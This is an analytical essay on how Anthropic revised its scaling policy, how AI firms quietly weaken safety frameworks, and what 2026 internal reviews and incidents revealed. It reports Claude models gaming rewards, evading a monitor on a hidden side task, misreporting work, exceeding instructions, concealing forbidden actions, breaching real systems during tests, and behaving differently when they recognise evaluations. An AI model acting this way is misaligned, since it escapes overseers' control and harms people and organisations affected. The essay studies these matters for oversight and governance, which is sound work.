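When OpenAI's checks disagreed in April 2025, it had no published rule for deciding which should prevail. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been writing rules for such decisions since September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out how often it would test its models for dangerous abilities and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, removing the commitment to pause unilaterally and nearly all of the original testing rules, and adding public risk reports and some outside review.

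### The 2023 rules

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 was stricter. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise such policies, quotes Anthropic's original promise to stop scaling up its models, or hold back new ones, if their abilities grew faster than it could put the required safeguards in place.

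Anthropic had to run its tests every three months, and also whenever a model's *effective compute* had grown fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. The tests also had to include a safety buffer, so that a model that passed could grow sixfold in effective compute before reaching the threshold.

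These numbers depended on one another. If the next test came only after a fourfold increase, the sixfold buffer left a spare factor of 6/4, or 1.5, for improvements that effective compute does not capture, such as better fine-tuning. Suppose that three months of those improvements are worth a factor of 1.3. The total increase is then 4 × 1.3 = 5.2, which is within the buffer, so the test comes in time. Over six months the improvements are worth 1.3², or about 1.7, which brings the total to about 6.8, and the model could cross the threshold before anyone tested it.

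### Missed requirements in October 2024

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024 and disclosed several failures to follow it. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists them:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy without first changing the policy, which one reading of the text required.
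- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance.
- The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all of these posed minimal risk. That is easier to accept for the three days than for the missing techniques, one of which was letting the model try a task several times and keep its best answer. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A test that allows one attempt would therefore make the model look much safer than it would be with a user who could try repeatedly and check the answers. Anthropic believed it had not underestimated its models' capabilities by much, and it began to track such gaps.

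The same month, Anthropic issued version 2.0 and lengthened the interval from three months to six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. This is reasonable, since four hurried rounds a year may reveal less than two careful ones.

But when Anthropic allowed more time between tests, it also dropped the numerical buffer that would have shown whether the extra time was safe. It did so because nobody could reliably predict how far a model was from a threshold. Instead, it asked for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities. It considered the risk minimal "at present" because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

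Under the original policy, a model that became able to copy itself and operate independently would have automatically triggered the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 instead required more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that such abilities, at the level it had first chosen, called for ASL-3.

### From fixed tests to an overall argument

Anthropic previously specified its tests in advance. The most important change in version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, was that Anthropic instead had to use all the available evidence to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

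Anthropic's reason was that fixed tests become outdated. They may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justifies, and its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Drug trials have less of this problem, because death within 28 days means the same thing at the end of a trial as at the beginning. Later experience supported this reasoning. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low. They could not show that the risk was high either, because passing a knowledge test does not prove that a model would help someone make a weapon in a laboratory.

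An overall argument can be much stronger or much weaker than a single fixed test, depending on how the company treats bad results. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and each of five independent tests has a 20% chance of missing this. If the company relies on one test chosen in advance, it will miss the crossing 20% of the time. If it runs all five and relies on the most reassuring result, it will miss the crossing 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If it may proceed only when all five results are favorable, it will wrongly proceed about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). Under version 2.0, Anthropic was to gather all the evidence in one report and invite criticism from staff and outside experts, which makes a bad result harder to ignore, but the policy did not set in advance how many bad results would be too many.

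### A narrower security standard before Claude Opus 4

In March 2025, version 2.1 dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models at the level below. Anthropic now found this unnecessarily complex because dangerous abilities did not emerge in neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

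On May 14, Anthropic changed the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a government, from the threats it covered. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3.

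Anthropic called this a minor revision and based it on how the harm would probably occur. The main biological danger was that large numbers of people would gain access to a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to bypass its restrictions, than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument is incomplete because anyone could copy a stolen model once an employee published it. Having few capable employees makes a leak less likely but does not limit how many people it would reach.

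The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic loosened the standard days before first having to meet it. The changelog does not indicate whether Anthropic could have met the earlier wording, and the timing alone does not establish a motive.

### A threshold that became hard to rule out

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

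Anthropic responded by doing more than its rules required. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to explain how it was controlling the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed it, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had already promised to do for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

Outside reviewers found the evidence on automated research weak. METR (2026) examined that part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and agreed that the danger of a catastrophe was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. The evidence that persuaded METR included its own tests and the lack of public reports, since the model's release, of Opus 4.6 automating research in any key field. The lack of reports after release could not have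 supported the decision to release the model.

### Version 3.0 removes the unilateral pause

Two weeks after that admission, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with Version 3.0, which separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the strictest safeguards into its industry recommendations, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

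The promise to pause had already become less direct. Zhu notes that under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not implement ASL-3 safeguards immediately, it had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and could use simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to stop training a model comparable to one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Version 3.0 removed this requirement and a related one to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

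In their place, Anthropic made commitments that depend on what its competitors do. They apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
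| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these requires a delay in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, which leaves the decision to its judgment.

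#### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, and better evidence was slow to arrive. It had supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, but more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Second, governments had done less than it had hoped, because they had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety. Third, one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

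Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It preferred to admit the problem before its models reached those levels.

The third reason, the difficulty of providing the safeguards, does not justify the change by itself, because the original policy required Anthropic to pause when it could not provide them. To justify dropping that requirement, Anthropic also needed to show that pausing while others continued would do little good or cause harm. It argued that if a careful developer did this, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

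Whether that argument works depends on how competitors would react. Suppose four developers have equal market shares, and the careful one creates 1 unit of risk and the others create 3 each, for a total of 10. If the careful developer pauses and its customers move to the others, whose risk grows in proportion, the total rises to 12. But if the pause also persuades the others to cut their risk by more than a sixth, the total falls below 10.

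There is evidence for both reactions. Anthropic says in the same announcement that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, so companies can follow one another's example. Exceptions to these policies have also spread. According to Zhu, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind later added a provision letting it weigh its own risk against its competitors'.

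#### Was the pause ever a commitment?

A promise to pause until safeguards are in place constrains a company only when those safeguards are hard to provide. If the company can rewrite the promise at that point, critics can fairly argue that it committed only to what it would have done anyway. Under the current rules, Anthropic can change its policy without any outsider's agreement. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

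The dates partly support the critics, because Anthropic gave up the pause while it was struggling to show that its models were below a threshold. However, it had not declared that threshold crossed, and the requirements it described as impossible to meet alone belonged to higher levels.

As evidence that the policy did constrain it, Anthropic can point to the systems it built to meet the ASL-3 standard in 2025, which screen what users ask and what the model answers for dangerous biological and chemical content. It says the policy pushed it to develop them. Anthropic also never presented the policy as permanent, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. Given that warning, readers should have treated the pause as a strong intention, which is less than someone would have expected after hearing only that Anthropic would stop if its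 safeguards fell short.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, gives a rather negative first reaction to the new version but notes that Anthropic had not lowered the safeguards it already had in place. Version 3.0 therefore affected the models of early 2026 less than it affected the public's assurance about later ones.

### Rewording the research threshold, then reaching it

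Version 3.0 defined one form of its threshold for automated research as AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. This could mean either that AI was improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic specified the first meaning in version 3.1, in April 2026, and called the change a clarification.

The first meaning is harder to satisfy. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so progress may not keep up with their productivity. If progress grew with the square root of productivity, doubling productivity would speed up progress by only 41%, and productivity would have to quadruple before progress doubled.

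Anthropic narrowed the definition again in version 3.4, on July 8. Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a shortage of data would have cut this to threefold, and AI tools bring it back to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been without AI, because two years of threefold growth make a ninefold increase. Under the new wording this does not count, because progress is no faster than before. To count, effective compute would have to grow 81-fold in a year, which is as much as it normally grows in two.

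Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. If other factors keep slowing progress, the trend may stay level. This reasoning is sensible for a threshold about runaway growth, but a company in which AI does half of the research faces other dangers even at a steady pace, such as losing track of what its systems are doing.

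According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

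If the normal rate is ninefold a year, a factor of 1.97 means 76-fold growth (9¹·⁹⁷), while a factor of 2 means 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, so the decision depended on judgment despite the numerical threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) observed that Anthropic's thresholds had grown from simple statements into more detailed ones. He also complained that Anthropic had conceded several of his objections in the report without changing its conclusions.

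On November 5, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the policy's threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect".

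The announcement is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic kept rewording the threshold to avoid ever crossing it. A forecast can also trigger safeguards sooner than a measurement of research that has already happened. However, Zinner notes that outsiders cannot check the forecasts, because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from describing some of them.

Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences than under a strict pause rule. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and systematic checks of how its models behave. It must obtain an outside review whenever it significantly redacts a Risk Report that covers models past the threshold. It has to delay development only in the first two situations in the table above.

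On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause did not cover development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to slow it down and proposed legal limits on its speed. A voluntary pause can protect people as well as a promised one, but because Anthropic had not promised this one, nobody could have relied on it beforehand.

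Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page, on December 2.

### Which changes were erosion?

Most of the main changes resemble one of the four forms of erosion, but erosion also requires that good results or a good record prompted the change. Anthropic mostly gave other reasons:

| Change | Version | Form it resembles | Anthropic's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
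| Tests every six months instead of three | 2.0 | Skipping | Hurried tests were worse tests |
| Overall argument instead of fixed tests | 2.0 | Substitution | Fixed tests go out of date |
| Rough estimates instead of a sixfold buffer | 2.0 | Substitution | Nobody could measure the buffer, and smooth progress made the risk seem minimal |
| Autonomy threshold becomes a prompt for more tests | 2.0 | Redefinition | The abilities seemed less dangerous than first thought |
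| No promise to define the next level's tests early | 2.1 | Skipping | Abilities do not come in neat levels |
| More insiders outside the security standard | 2.2 | Redefinition | Few employees could steal a model |
| No unilateral pause | 3.0 | None | Competition, and safeguards that one company cannot provide |
| Narrower meaning of faster progress | 3.1, 3.4 | Redefinition | The threshold should detect runaway growth |

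The buffer is the clearest case of reassurance, because Anthropic defended its absence partly by saying that abilities had improved smoothly so far. That record was weak evidence about whether a sudden jump would occur, and the buffer was meant to guard against such jumps. Anthropic recognized this when it wrote that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

Removing the pause fits none of the forms because it changed what Anthropic must do after a bad result, not the evidence it needs. In 2024, Anthropic broke a rule by running tests late, but it did not weaken the rule. Several revisions strengthened the policy. Version 3.2, for example, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

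### Silent revisions across the industry

Anthropic is easier to criticize than most of its competitors because it publishes more about its changes. Zhu, a researcher at the University of Oxford, set out to measure how much other companies change their safety frameworks and how much of that they disclose. Zhu collected the frameworks of twelve AI developers, but only seven had published at least two versions to compare.

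Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, whether worded as strongly as "must" or as weakly as "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it affected the commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision could tell that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

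| Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them | 230 of 306 | 75% |
| Material changes that the developer's account did not fully identify (strict standard) | 252 of 392 | 64% |
| Material changes that the account did not identify even in general terms (lenient standard) | 118 of 392 | 30% |

The gap between the strict and lenient figures comes from vague announcements. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined a threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It later removed the number and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Readers of the announcement would learn that the definitions had changed, but not that one had become less exact. Other companies were more open. Meta, for example, stated in its changelog that it had changed the response to a high-risk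 model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

The 75% figure is the share of material changes to existing commitments that were weakenings, not a measure of how much weaker the frameworks became. With the 173 new commitments included, the share falls to about 48%. The 75% figure also counts every change equally, however important, and treats a commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another as weaker. Leaving out those mixed cases lowers it to 70%.

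Zhu's count for Anthropic is more lopsided, with 56 commitments weakened, removed or relocated from version 2.2 to 3.0, 4 strengthened and 26 added. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up the unilateral pause, but did not mention that it was also dropping a promise to keep a list of other abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

The study relied heavily on language models. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. Other Claude models repeated the coding as a check, but no other person coded the documents independently. The models' coding mostly matched Zhu's on whether a commitment had changed, but matched less often on whether the developer had fully announced the change. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30% and the strict one from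 67% to 64%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also one of the companies in the study, though the findings about it do not suggest bias in its favor.

Under the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considered two explanations. The first is what Diane Vaughan, in her work on the Challenger disaster, called structural secrecy. Specialists in a large organization see only their own part, so the people who write a changelog may describe the changes they intended and overlook the rest. This would explain why changelogs omit changes, but not why they omit weakenings more often. The second explanation is that organizations tend to describe what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu declined to infer intent, because the writers may just be enthusiastic about the new measures. The difference almost disappears under the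 lenient standard, where developers failed to identify 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings.

Zhu did not classify the reasons for the changes, so the study cannot show how many were erosion. A company may weaken a commitment because its tests went well, because a competitor moved first, or because the original rule was poor. But outsiders can ask for the reason only if they know about the change. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes *redlines*, copies of a policy with every change marked. It has published them for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Laws in California and the European Union require companies to explain their revisions, but not to list every commitment that has changed.

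## Claude Mythos: a one-day review and wider trust inside the company

On February 24, 2026, the day it published version 3.0 of its scaling policy, Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had first held the model back for a 24-hour review, which it had not done with any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model behaved better on average than any previous Claude, so staff gave it more freedom and supervised it less. It also reports that Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use and that the review had missed the most worrying kinds of behavior.

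### Why internal use is a kind of release

Software companies often try a new version on their own employees first. Microsoft's engineers ran each build of Windows before any volunteer did, which made sense because a faulty build would mostly harm the computer it ran on. An AI agent can also act on the systems around it, and inside the company that made it, those may include the code and computers that will train the next model.

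Internal use also starts before most outsiders can examine a model. Anthropic published the system card on April 7, six weeks after staff got access. The company had decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it only to selected organizations for defensive security work. That decision did not reduce the risk inside Anthropic, where staff were already using the model widely.

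Anthropic had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as it judged a version ready, based on tests it ran during training. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic wanted more assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems.

### What the review covered

During the review, Anthropic kept the model out of its internal agent tools and let only a small group test it. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They included:

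- an automated audit, which the team also ran with the model's internal signs of recognizing a test suppressed,
- checks on whether the model could evade safeguards or would deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities,
- a measurement of how well it could reason without writing its reasoning down,
- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had given to coding agents,
- a look at its recent behavior in training, and
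- attempts by security specialists to get it to steal model weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing unwanted goals, and recommended going ahead. The model refused to help steal weights or keys even under pressure. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It also sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Research leaders considered the findings before they allowed the model to be used in the agent tools.

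The review added a check and Anthropic did not cut it short, so it was not erosion. Anthropic was also willing to lose time on this model. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). But Anthropic does not say in its account of the review that it had decided beforehand which results would keep the model out of internal use.

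### What one day could not show

Anthropic described the review as "a coarse go/no-go check" and listed several weaknesses. The team should have rehearsed its tests on an earlier version of the model. The deadline encouraged people to look for blatant failures. Limiting access to a few testers reduced the danger, but those testers could not try as many kinds of task as the whole company would. Most importantly, the review did not test the model hard enough on the tasks that worried Anthropic most, which were long tasks the model carried out as an agent, partly because the automated auditor could not easily simulate a very long session.

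Rare behavior is also hard to find in a small sample. When Anthropic later monitored internal use, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses and clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002%. By the rule of three, a team needs about 1.5 million responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of behavior that occurs in 0.0002% of them. The test must also cover the situations in which the behavior occurs.

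A company can collect that many responses in a day by running many copies of the model at once, but each copy can run for only a day. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed later in the year, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the longest would not have finished within the one-day review.

### More freedom for a better-behaved model

Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-aligned model so far by almost every measure the company had. In Anthropic's tests, attempts to misuse it succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and deceptive behavior also fell by more than half. Anthropic wrote that it had "accordingly" come to use the model quite broadly, often with "greater affordances [tools and permissions to act] and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models.

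Good behavior was therefore a documented reason for the extra trust, but not the only one. A more capable model gets more done when left alone, and Anthropic acknowledged that this gives users a natural incentive to supervise it less. Its account does not separate the effect of good behavior from that of capability. It also mentions no earlier rule about how closely staff had to supervise a model, so this was not erosion in the strict sense, although people relied on a good record in a similar way.

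Most of the incidents happened when the model pushed too hard to finish a task. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. Another early version publicly posted internal technical material, which the user had not wanted. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something they seemed to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Nearly all the incidents involved versions that Anthropic later improved with further training. Anthropic found no clear case of concealment in the final version.

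Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. It had seen loosely similar behavior in training, but could not tell what this meant for real work.

Employees would not have learned much from their own experience either. Suppose 1,000 employees each give an agent 500 tasks, and 1 task in 10,000 ends in a reckless action. The company should expect 50 such actions, but each employee has about a 95% chance (0.9999⁵⁰⁰) of seeing none. Almost all of them could honestly report no reckless actions. This differs from the normalization of deviance at NASA, because most of these employees would never have seen a fault.

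### How fewer failures can do more harm

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had released. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs.

The total harm from an agent depends on four quantities:

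total harm = tasks × failure rate × share of failures nobody stops × harm per failure

Suppose a company replaces one agent with another that fails half as often. Because it seems reliable, staff give it four times as many tasks, check on it less, and let it use more important systems. With invented figures, the result might be:

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per week | 10,000 | 40,000 |
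| Reckless actions per 1,000 tasks | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share that staff stop in time | 80% | 60% |
| Repair time for each one they miss | 5 hours | 15 hours |
| Total repair time per week | 10 hours | 120 hours |

Total harm rises twelvefold, partly because the agent is used more and partly because the harm per task triples. To keep the total at 10 hours, the new agent would have to fail 1/24 as often as the old one, but its failure rate is only halved.

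The company might still benefit overall, because 30,000 extra tasks may be worth far more than 110 hours of repairs. But repair time is a poor measure of harms that nobody can repair, such as a leaked secret. Anthropic therefore urged the organizations using Mythos Preview not to use it where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the models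 did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built the test environment.

The incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic at first judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the main problem was the test setup. It was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack when it recognized that the target was real.

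Both judgments changed within six weeks. On September 9, Anthropic published a longer assessment that found the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When its researchers restarted the research model from different points in the original run, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic's cautious optimism had rested partly on that single good run, and repeating it gave worse results, much as longer trials did for some of the drugs described earlier.

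The assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5. When researchers changed the record of its run to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a similar exercise, it did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic still described the behavior as narrow, because the models were trying to complete their assigned task and had not concealed what they did. It also thought such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where people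 do not tell the model to attack anything and extra safeguards apply.

The UK's AI Security Institute had meanwhile reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic said in September that it would assess that incident separately. On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes examples from both settings.

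A test that uses fictional companies can look harmless, just as internal use can look safer than a public launch. Anthropic spent the spring strengthening its security, partly because its use of AI agents had outgrown its older methods of supervision. It later acknowledged that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it began searching its records, and later resumed them with stronger isolation and a monitor that can block actions before they happen. It now follows the practices it asks of its partners, which include turning internet access off by default and confirming that it is off before each evaluation.

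The incidents also led Anthropic to raise its overall estimate of alignment risk. Anthropic (2026) had rated the risk from Mythos 5 as "very low" in June. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, it changed the rating to "low", citing the uncertainty the incidents had created. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for the next model.

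Outsiders had limited ways to check the revised rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the four incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR much wider access, including to employees and to records from outside the incident period.

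### Did Anthropic keep the one-day review?

In April, Anthropic promised to repeat the review for future models and to improve it with rehearsals and more tests inside its real agent tools. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section titled "Pre-internal-deployment review process", which suggests that some form of review still existed after Mythos 5. Unlike the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and the one for Mythos 5.1 have no separate section on the review, but this does not mean that Anthropic dropped it.

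This evidence does not show whether the review still lasted one day for Mythos 5 and 5.1. It also does not cover Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9.

### Tests that a model recognizes

A good test result is reassuring only if an unsafe model would probably have done worse. If a model behaves better because it recognizes a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. The model may mention the test in its written reasoning, but its awareness may also show only in its internal activity.

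Researchers have measured evaluation awareness in different ways. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview during its main set of behavioral tests and, in about 29% of them, found signs that the model was considering that it might be in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains the stricter measure Anthropic used for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each test record, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. The post also gives results on this measure for three earlier models.

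| Model | Share of tests | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 29% | Internal signs of considering that it might be a test |
| Opus 5 | 32% | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | Same |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | Same |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Same |

The first figure cannot be compared with the others, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behavior. The other four suggest a real increase.

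Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 tests. By the rule of three, its rate of bad behavior in similar situations is probably no more than 0.3%. But if it recognized 43% of the tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 570 provide evidence, and the limit rises to about 0.5%. If it recognized 90%, only 100 tests would count, and the limit would be about 3%. The remaining tests may also be the least useful, because dramatic scenarios that could reveal serious misbehavior are probably easier to recognize as tests.

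This calculation assumes that a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, but it could also behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking a simulation. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% rate could overstate how often they would take such actions against real systems. However, Mythos 5 had also stated that its surroundings were simulated when they were real.

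cheema therefore argues that Anthropic should report how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behavior, and in which direction, as well as how often it occurs. The system card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no such estimate, in cheema's view. One way to get it is to suppress the internal signs of awareness and repeat the same tests, as the team did for part of the 24-hour review. If bad behavior rose from 1% to 3%, for example, the original result would have made the model look three times safer than it was without that awareness. The method is imperfect, since suppressing those signs may also affect other parts of the model's reasoning.

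## Which institutional designs protect a planned test

In most of the cases from Xigris to Claude Mythos, the people who wanted to go ahead could change the plan themselves or had never made one strict enough to stop them.

| Case | Form of erosion | What reassured people | Who could change the plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xigris trial | None: it stopped at a planned boundary | Fewer deaths at the second look | Eli Lilly, on a committee's advice | Later trials found no benefit |
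| Makena trial | None: it stopped at a planned boundary | Fewer preterm births | The trial's organizers | A later trial found no benefit |
| AML12 | None: it continued | An apparent halving of deaths, which the committee doubted | The trial's organizers, on a committee's advice | The benefit disappeared |
| Covid-19 vaccines, two-month rule | None: the rule held | Nothing yet, when the White House objected | The FDA, under White House pressure | Authorization came after the wait |
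| Covid-19 vaccines, two-year plan | Shortening | Strong short-term protection | Pfizer and Moderna | Researchers lost the long-term comparison |
| Windows 10, October 2018 | Skipping and substitution | An earlier ring had caught serious bugs | Microsoft | The update deleted files |
| CrowdStrike | None: no rule required stages | Four earlier files had worked | CrowdStrike | More than 8.5 million computers crashed |
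| Cloudflare | None: no rule required stages | The December change seemed harmless | Cloudflare | Two large outages |
| GPT-4o update | Borderline: no launch threshold | Users' approval | OpenAI | OpenAI withdrew it within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None: OpenAI withheld it | Expected gains, which did not prevail | OpenAI | No release |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Substitution, for the safety buffer | Smooth progress so far | Anthropic's board | Less assurance about later models |
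| Claude Mythos Preview | None: no earlier rule on supervision | Better behavior than earlier models | Anthropic | A few dozen significant incidents |

Only three of the twelve rows clearly show a planned test being weakened. Pfizer and Moderna shortened their comparison, Microsoft skipped a stage (if its brief explanation is accurate), and Anthropic dropped its safety buffer partly because progress had been smooth. Each company could make the change without anyone else's agreement. More of the damage came from plans that required too little testing, as at CrowdStrike.

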